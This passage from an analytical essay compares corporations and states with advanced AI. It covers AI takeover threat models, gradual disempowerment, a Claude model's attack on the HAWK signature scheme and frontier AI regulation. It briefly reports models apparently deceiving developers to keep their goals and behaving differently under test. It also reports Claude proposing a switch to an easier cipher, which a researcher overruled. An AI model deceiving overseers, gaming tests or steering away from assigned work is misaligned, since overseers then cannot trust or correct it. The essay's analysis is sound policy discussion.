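Miles's other limit is speed. Throughput is how much work a system completes in a given time, and latency is how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. A hard disk sent by post has high throughput because it holds a lot of data, but high latency because it takes days to arrive. Similarly, corporations can raise their throughput by hiring, but extra people don't help when each step depends on the one before, and no corporation can think faster than the people in it. Miles believes this slowness is a big part of why governments manage to control corporations at all. Software could have both high throughput and low latency.

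### Rivals, members and self-improvement

Arbital adds several differences unrelated to how well teams think. A corporation's intelligence comes almost entirely from its people, and it cannot rewrite how their minds work. A machine might be able to improve its own algorithms and use the gains to improve them further. Arbital says corporations show little interest even in modest improvements. For example, very few run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on how projects will turn out, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

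An opposing essay, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, points out that all kinds of organizations hire analysts and buy analytical software to make better decisions. But these measures improve an organization's tools and its choice of people more than the people themselves. A company can escape that limit by handing its thinking to AI, though the AI is then doing the work.

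Corporations also operate among equally strong rivals, governments, trading partners and a public with opinions, all made up of people who think at the same speed. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI project two months ahead of the next one. If the leading machine thinks much faster than people do, those two months could be enough for it to get far ahead of everyone else.

The last difference is that corporations need their members' cooperation, while a paperclip maximizer has no staff who might refuse an order or testify in court. Arbital agrees that tobacco companies have acted psychopathically, but says the people in them "might balk" at being turned into paperclips. Executives also have interests of their own. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, most of the profit would go to the company, while the people who arranged it would risk prison.

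Most of Arbital's points about machines describe what might happen, whereas its points about people are observations. Nobody knows how much a machine would gain from improving itself. The paperclip maximizer's desire to kill everyone is an assumption of the thought experiment and isn't evidence that anybody will build such a machine.

Still, the list is long enough to make claim 4 doubtful. According to Arbital, anyone who calls corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable is "derailing" the discussion. Kuipers comes close to this when he calls the risk of a robot takeover very small and moves straight on to corporations. Hillis's idea of practising on corporations first only helps if the lessons carry over to machines. They may not, because rules for corporations work partly by frightening executives and can still work when they are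 slow.

### An attack found in sixty hours

The machines were hypothetical when Arbital and Miles made these comparisons, but a case from July 2026 allows a partial check. It involves HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

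Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a serious attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on managing the project. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme, as Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*.

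Dividing two years by 60 hours doesn't give the machine's advantage in speed, because the reviewers had other work and other candidates to examine, and nobody knows how many hours they spent on HAWK. But public review is a good example of how organizations use throughput, since it invites a whole profession to look for flaws at the same time. The model showed the low latency Miles expected from software by doing one long piece of work quickly. It read the literature, found the idea, ran experiments and checked the attack, and much of this had to happen in order.

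The model also worked as a team, with several copies acting as separate agents that shared the task and exchanged messages. One agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two discussed it until they agreed. So the machine faced Miles's problem of recognizing a good idea, and handled it as a sensible organization would, by getting a second opinion.

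Anthropic's other result was an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), described such checking as the new bottleneck. The HAWK attack avoided this bottleneck because anyone can run the code on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. Where people have to confirm each result by hand, their speed limits progress even if the machine finishes in days.

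The case provides much less evidence about strategy. Green pointed out that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and that the model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before. He did not consider the work superintelligent. Cryptanalysis also has no opponent who changes plans in response, as a competitor or government would.

The case also doesn't show that the model had goals of its own. People chose the targets and had to keep the model working on them. On AES, Claude first said that no improvement was possible, and later proposed switching to an easier cipher, but the researcher told it not to.

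### Why corporations have not destroyed humanity

The standard argument for AI catastrophe has three steps. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Those goals will probably be disastrous for people, because good goals are hard to specify and any particular goal is hard to instil. Such systems would be able to take control of the future, suddenly or by gradually gathering power.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replaced the AI systems in the argument for existential risk with corporations and found that most of it still worked. Companies that pursue goals do better than those that don't. A goal such as maximizing revenue can be useful for a while and harmful later. Corporations also have more resources than individuals. But they have not destroyed humanity, and few people expect them to, so the argument seems to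 prove too much.

Grace expected defenders of the argument about AI to answer that corporations consist of humans, are not smart enough or are not coherent enough. She replied that any of these might be right, but that the argument then has to include them in order to apply to machines and not to corporations. She still thought the risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but not an overwhelmingly likely disaster.

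Jenner and Treutlein (2022) try to meet this fair demand in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They say that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, because each employs only a small part of it, and its employees are hard to coordinate and only partly share its aims. AI has no such limit, in their view, and people will keep building more capable systems because they want harder things done. Catastrophe then requires machines that can overpower everybody, rather than machines that are merely smarter than one person, and no corporation has ever had that much power. This protects the argument from Grace's reversal, but the argument now depends on a forecast that AI will become that powerful before people learn to align it.

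States are a harder test than corporations because they are much more powerful. They have built nuclear arsenals and more than once come close to using them, and some have brought disaster on millions of their own people. No government would let a corporation keep nuclear weapons, so corporations may have a better record partly because more powerful states restrain them. But no state has wiped out humanity or ruled all of it. Organizations as a whole therefore have a worse record than Grace's example implies, though one that falls well short of the catastrophe the argument predicts.

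Organizations' records might have been worse if they were faster or their members could not refuse, and machines may offer neither protection. Competition between organizations may also have limited the harm, and machines might have rivals too. Evans and colleagues expect billions of AI agents and no single dominant mind. They want institutions in which AI systems check one another, such as a labour department's AI auditing a company's hiring algorithm. They expect many agents because earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new ways of living together. Even so, the agents may not be evenly matched, and copies of one model might cooperate far more readily than rival companies do.

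### Whether either of them is an agent

Grace and her critics discuss what machines with goals would do. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that today's large models are not the kind of thing that can have goals. They agree with Hillis, whom Gopnik debated in 2019, that AI resembles markets and bureaucracies, but draw almost the opposite conclusion.

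They call these institutions social technologies, which help people coordinate by compressing information. A price reduces everything that producers and buyers know to one number. Such summaries always leave something out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to housing. Large models compress the text and images people have produced, and can also rearrange them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. On this view, people see an agent in a chatbot, as they do in a market or a state, because agents are easier to think about.

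If this is right, claim 1 is wrong about organizations as well as machines. But Hillis only required goals that direct action, while Farrell and colleagues also require an agent to perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do this, but in March 2025 they judged all existing systems to be very far from it. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the main thesis in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, and called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

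The agents that attacked HAWK fit this description poorly. They read papers, ran experiments, dropped ideas that failed and tested the code they had written, so they perceived, acted and revised, though only within a computer. They also meet the minimal definition in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which requires a goal, perception and action. A thermostat meets that definition too, but the agents also pass most of Farrell and colleagues' stricter test. They fall short only in designing new goals, since Anthropic's staff gave them theirs.

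Something can also be both a social technology and an agent. A tax office compresses information about millions of people and also collects taxes from them. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, seems to have moved toward this view. A year later, he and new co-authors wrote that a corporation or state acts with a "collective agency" that no member fully controls. They saw the beginnings of something similar in AI agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results.

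The sceptics have a better point about coherence. Farrell and Shalizi note that optimizers train language models but the models are not optimizers, and they cite research in which the models become "hot messes" as they go on reasoning. Grace allows for such systems. Her examples include an AI that uses strategic plans and business forecasts to try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, but never considers manipulating everybody's brains. Such an AI would be much more like a corporation than a paperclip maximizer.

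Jenner and Treutlein doubt that AI can stay like this as the tasks get harder. They argue that a system that reliably does what all of humanity cannot must find strange new methods, and that most such methods include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. The agents found the attack on HAWK, which had eluded the experts, with familiar tools and without any such step. But the agents were working in a closed environment on a problem that mathematics and computing could solve, while making Walmart more profitable means dealing with people.

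## What the comparison implies for governing companies and AI

Claim 4 is partly advice to deal with organizations first. One way to test it is to ask what Hillis, Stross, Chiang and Runciman would each have people do.

### Hillis's easier job

Hillis said that writing rules for corporations "ought to be an easier job" than writing them for superintelligent machines, because people could try the rules out immediately. Later in the discussion, the novelist Ian McEwan proposed taxing robots like human workers, so that everybody would have a stake in them. Axelrod replied that corporations were already powerful enough to keep their taxes low. Hillis agreed and said that the chance to tax corporations had passed. He thought the world now ran on their emergent goals, and he saw no way to reverse that.

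A tax is about the simplest rule a state can impose on a company. If people can no longer impose even a tax, it is hard to see how they could build a code of ethics into a company.

The two remarks are compatible if Hillis meant that rules for corporations are easier to design, not easier to pass. He said that corporations had learned to hack the government, for example by tracking the details of bills in a way no individual can. But if a rule has to pass before its target is strong enough to block it, that is a reason to start with machines, which are still weak. AI systems belong to corporations, however, which can lobby against rules for them.

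Hillis probably exaggerated about tax. He also told the gathering that humans "aren't powerless" to influence corporations' goals. In 2021, two years after the talk, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15%. The United States later negotiated an exemption from much of it for its own multinationals, so there still seems to be some opportunity to influence corporations, though a limited one.

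### What Stross, Chiang and Runciman would do

Stross called regulators the usual tool for stopping paperclip maximizers from running amok, and credited them with some successes. In the 1930s, indicators and four-wheel brakes were optional extras on a car. Regulation made cars much safer, and governments banned leaded petrol and the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer.

But industries sometimes capture their regulators. Stross's example was Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telecoms company Verizon who was then running the American telecoms regulator. Such appointments are hard to avoid because most people who understand a complex industry work in it. Regulators are also slow. A European rule made websites warn visitors about cookies, small files that can track them. Stross thought this would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but the warnings arrived in 2011. Tim Berners-Lee,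 who invented the web, had said in 1995 that it went through five years' worth of change every year, and Stross said that by that measure the rule was nearly a century late.

Stross admitted that he did not know how governments should regulate new technologies, but he wanted oversight of the algorithms that decide what Facebook shows people, and a moral code for programmers, even one as simple as doing no harm. He also blamed many of the web's problems on the decision to fund it by advertising. This suggests that governments should step in before a business model becomes established, although hardly anybody in 1995 could have known what rule to write.

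Chiang wanted governments to provide the oversight that corporations cannot give themselves. He complained that Google, Facebook and Amazon escaped antitrust scrutiny because they dominated their markets without raising prices for consumers. He also wanted companies to reconsider their priorities, as a person might after a wake-up call, and to see that a bigger market share does not justify ignoring everything else. That second hope is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. If capitalism does not reward executives for insight, a company that reconsiders its priorities may lose business to one that doesn't, unless a regulator restrains both.

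Chiang returned to the subject in a 2023 New Yorker essay, *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* He compared AI to the management consultants bosses hire partly so they can blame unpopular decisions on expert advice. A company can blame an algorithm in the same way, even one it commissioned. In a post on his security blog, *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, Schneier (2023) quotes Chiang's argument that better-behaved software would not solve the problem. An AI that obeyed its instructions perfectly could still do as much harm as McKinsey. Somebody could build one that gave only socially beneficial advice, but most companies would prefer one that put shareholder value first.

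Runciman thinks people can't simply choose the human over the artificial, because states and corporations have been shaping human life for centuries. He says they will have to decide "what kind of artificiality we can live with", and which artificial agents give them "the best chance of still being us". In politics, according to Eagleton's New Statesman review, Runciman thinks that giving AI more power would get states better answers but worse accountability, and that involving the public more would do the reverse.

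The trade-off may not be that strict. Eagleton also brings up the invasion of Iraq, which the British public opposed because it did not believe the government's claim that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The public was right about the weapons. Accountability can also improve answers, because officials who expect awkward questions have a reason to check their work.

### What the tools for corporations presuppose

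Stross remarked that nobody can punch a corporation, but the law can act against its money, its permissions and its people. A charter limits what a company may do, and a state can revoke it. Courts make companies compensate the people they harm, regulators fine them, and prosecutors can charge their directors. Antitrust authorities can block a merger or break a company up.

Most of these tools work only if someone inside the company has something to lose. Directors fear prison, and managers fear losing their bonuses when a fine wipes out the year's profit. The tools also take time. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and in September 2025 announced remedies that did not include a break-up. By then, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and changed the search market. Five years is a long time even when dealing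 with a company, and a machine that works much faster than people could do a great deal in that time.

| Tool | Effect on a corporation | Effect on an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Charter or licence | Limits its activities | Direct in part: developers can train limits into the system or restrict its access |
| Liability and fines | Cost it money | Only the owner pays, unless the system has money and wants to keep it |
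| Prosecution | Threatens its directors with prison | Reaches only the people who built or used the system |
| Antitrust | Blocks mergers or splits the company | Reaches only the owner, and copies of one model may still act alike |
| Inspection | Opens its books and questions its staff | Direct: testers can run the system thousands of times |
| Closure | Ends its legal existence | Direct, if somebody can find and switch off every copy |

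Holding an AI system's owner liable is often enough. People who are liable for their dog's bites tend to keep it on a lead. But liability fails if the owner cannot control the system or if, as Chiang feared, managers can shift the blame onto the algorithm.

Machines are easier to inspect than corporations in one respect. Testers can run an AI model through a scenario a thousand times, changing one detail each time, to find out when it would break the law, which nobody can do with a board of directors. However, the model may behave differently in a test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites preliminary experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid losing their original goals. Experience with corporations would not prepare anyone for that problem, though regulators do know about companies that cheat on tests.

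### When organizations stop needing people

The people in an organization also do its work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a large part of why economies and states serve people as well as they do.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit influence on organizations. People exert explicit influence when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They exert implicit influence because organizations need their labour, thinking and cooperation. Companies pay wages, workers spend them, and so companies make things that workers want. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending was about 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and not to antagonize them too much, since soldiers can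 refuse an order.

AI could weaken both kinds of influence without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, a company that insists on human judgment will lose business to one that does not. As wages fall, companies have less reason to make what people want. If the state lives on taxes from AI profits, it has less reason to listen to voters, and if machines also do its policing, it has less reason to fear them.

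Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. These states can often ignore citizens who pay little tax, and use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still relies on human officials and soldiers, whom AI might also replace. The theory also has trouble explaining why governments look after pensioners, who do little paid work, though this is presumably because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less. Nobody can test this yet, because no state has ever been able to do without its people.

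The theory also depends on a forecast about technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stays worse than people at important kinds of work, organizations will still need people.

Kulveit and colleagues propose that the state tax AI profits and share out the money, but warn that people who depend on the state for their income have less power over it. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may pull ahead. They want to measure the problem too, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes.

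Hillis advises watching organizations, and this argument supports that advice better than his own examples do, because it does not assume a runaway machine. But it also means rules that work on today's corporations may stop working once those corporations need fewer people.

### A company that runs on its own product

Anthropic is a hybrid in Hillis's sense, and its machine part is growing quickly. In October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company needs before selling shares to the public. According to Infobae's report on the filing that month, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and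 development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

These figures do not show who sets Anthropic's goals. Builders do all the bricklaying on a house without deciding what the house is for. The share of major decisions made by AI, which Kulveit and colleagues want to track, would be better evidence. But the amount of work AI does still matters for supervision, because an engineer responsible for 45 times as much code cannot read it as closely and has to rely on tests or other AI systems to check it.

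The business plan is a better clue to the goals. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core of the plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If that is true, competition has narrowed the choices of the people in charge, as Stross's theory predicts. They would face the same competition even if they wrote all the code themselves.

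### Regulating the developer

If AI is becoming the brain of organizations, as Hillis says, it may make sense to regulate the whole organization. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose something close to this for frontier AI, the most capable systems. They want the law to apply to large developers as companies, whatever models they build.

The usual alternative is to regulate models that took more than a certain amount of computing to train. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller version of its o1 model, which reasons at length before answering. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Developers can also combine many small models that are each below it.

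Their illustrative law would instead cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They compare this to American financial regulation. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they have to watch the bank itself because its failings can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Likewise, an AI developer could let a rival state steal its methods or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and a rule about the properties of models would not address either failure.

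Regulating developers also eases Stross's problem of lag, since companies change more slowly than their models, and it keeps the law aimed at people who can be deterred. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility, without endorsing it, of requiring a developer to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

A developer could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending between several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, because courts already know how to look behind such arrangements and there are few firms to watch. They take more seriously the objection that the law would cover too little. If dangerous abilities spread, a model well behind the frontier might help somebody build a biological weapon, and its developer might never have spent $1 billion. They reply that the leading developers would still need special rules, but admit they have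 no very good answer for the other developers. Strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without international cooperation.

The proposal also leaves out most of the companies that Chiang and Kulveit worry about, such as insurers that use AI to refuse claims and employers that use it to replace staff, because they are not frontier developers.

Existing laws mostly set their scope by the model rather than the company that develops it. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that they usually define frontier models by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union. Laws in California and New York that impose transparency and safety duties on frontier developers took effect in 2026 (Hoover Institution, 2026). California's law also takes the company's size into account, applying its heavier duties only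 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

An article in Lawfare discusses another option, a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise it, and developers could appeal to the courts. Such a body could draw on the industry's expertise, but it would be vulnerable to the capture that Stross described. The article argues that careful design can guard against this.

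### Whether a charter restrains a company

Another approach is to write better goals into the company, which is roughly what Hillis asked for. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for getting the balance wrong. The law therefore protects directors who turn down profits for the public's sake but puts little pressure on others to do so.

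Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share for as long as enough of them stay. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

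The filing warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. In February 2026 the company had already dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, The Next Web reported that November. The charter did not prevent this. Anthropic is not unusual, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a summary by the advocacy group ARI, which says that within two years all three leading developers had weakened or sidestepped their safety promises.

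Anthropic could reasonably argue that if it paused alone, it would achieve little and leave the field to less careful rivals. In November it told Axios that it may still slow down or hold back. But a company that only wanted revenue could make the same argument, and the public cannot use the charter to challenge Anthropic in court.

Outside enforcement made a difference at OpenAI, which in May 2025 gave up a plan to free its business from the control of its non-profit parent after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those officials supervise charities and can take them to court. But Delaware's law on public benefit corporations gives nobody outside such a company a similar power to enforce its stated purpose.
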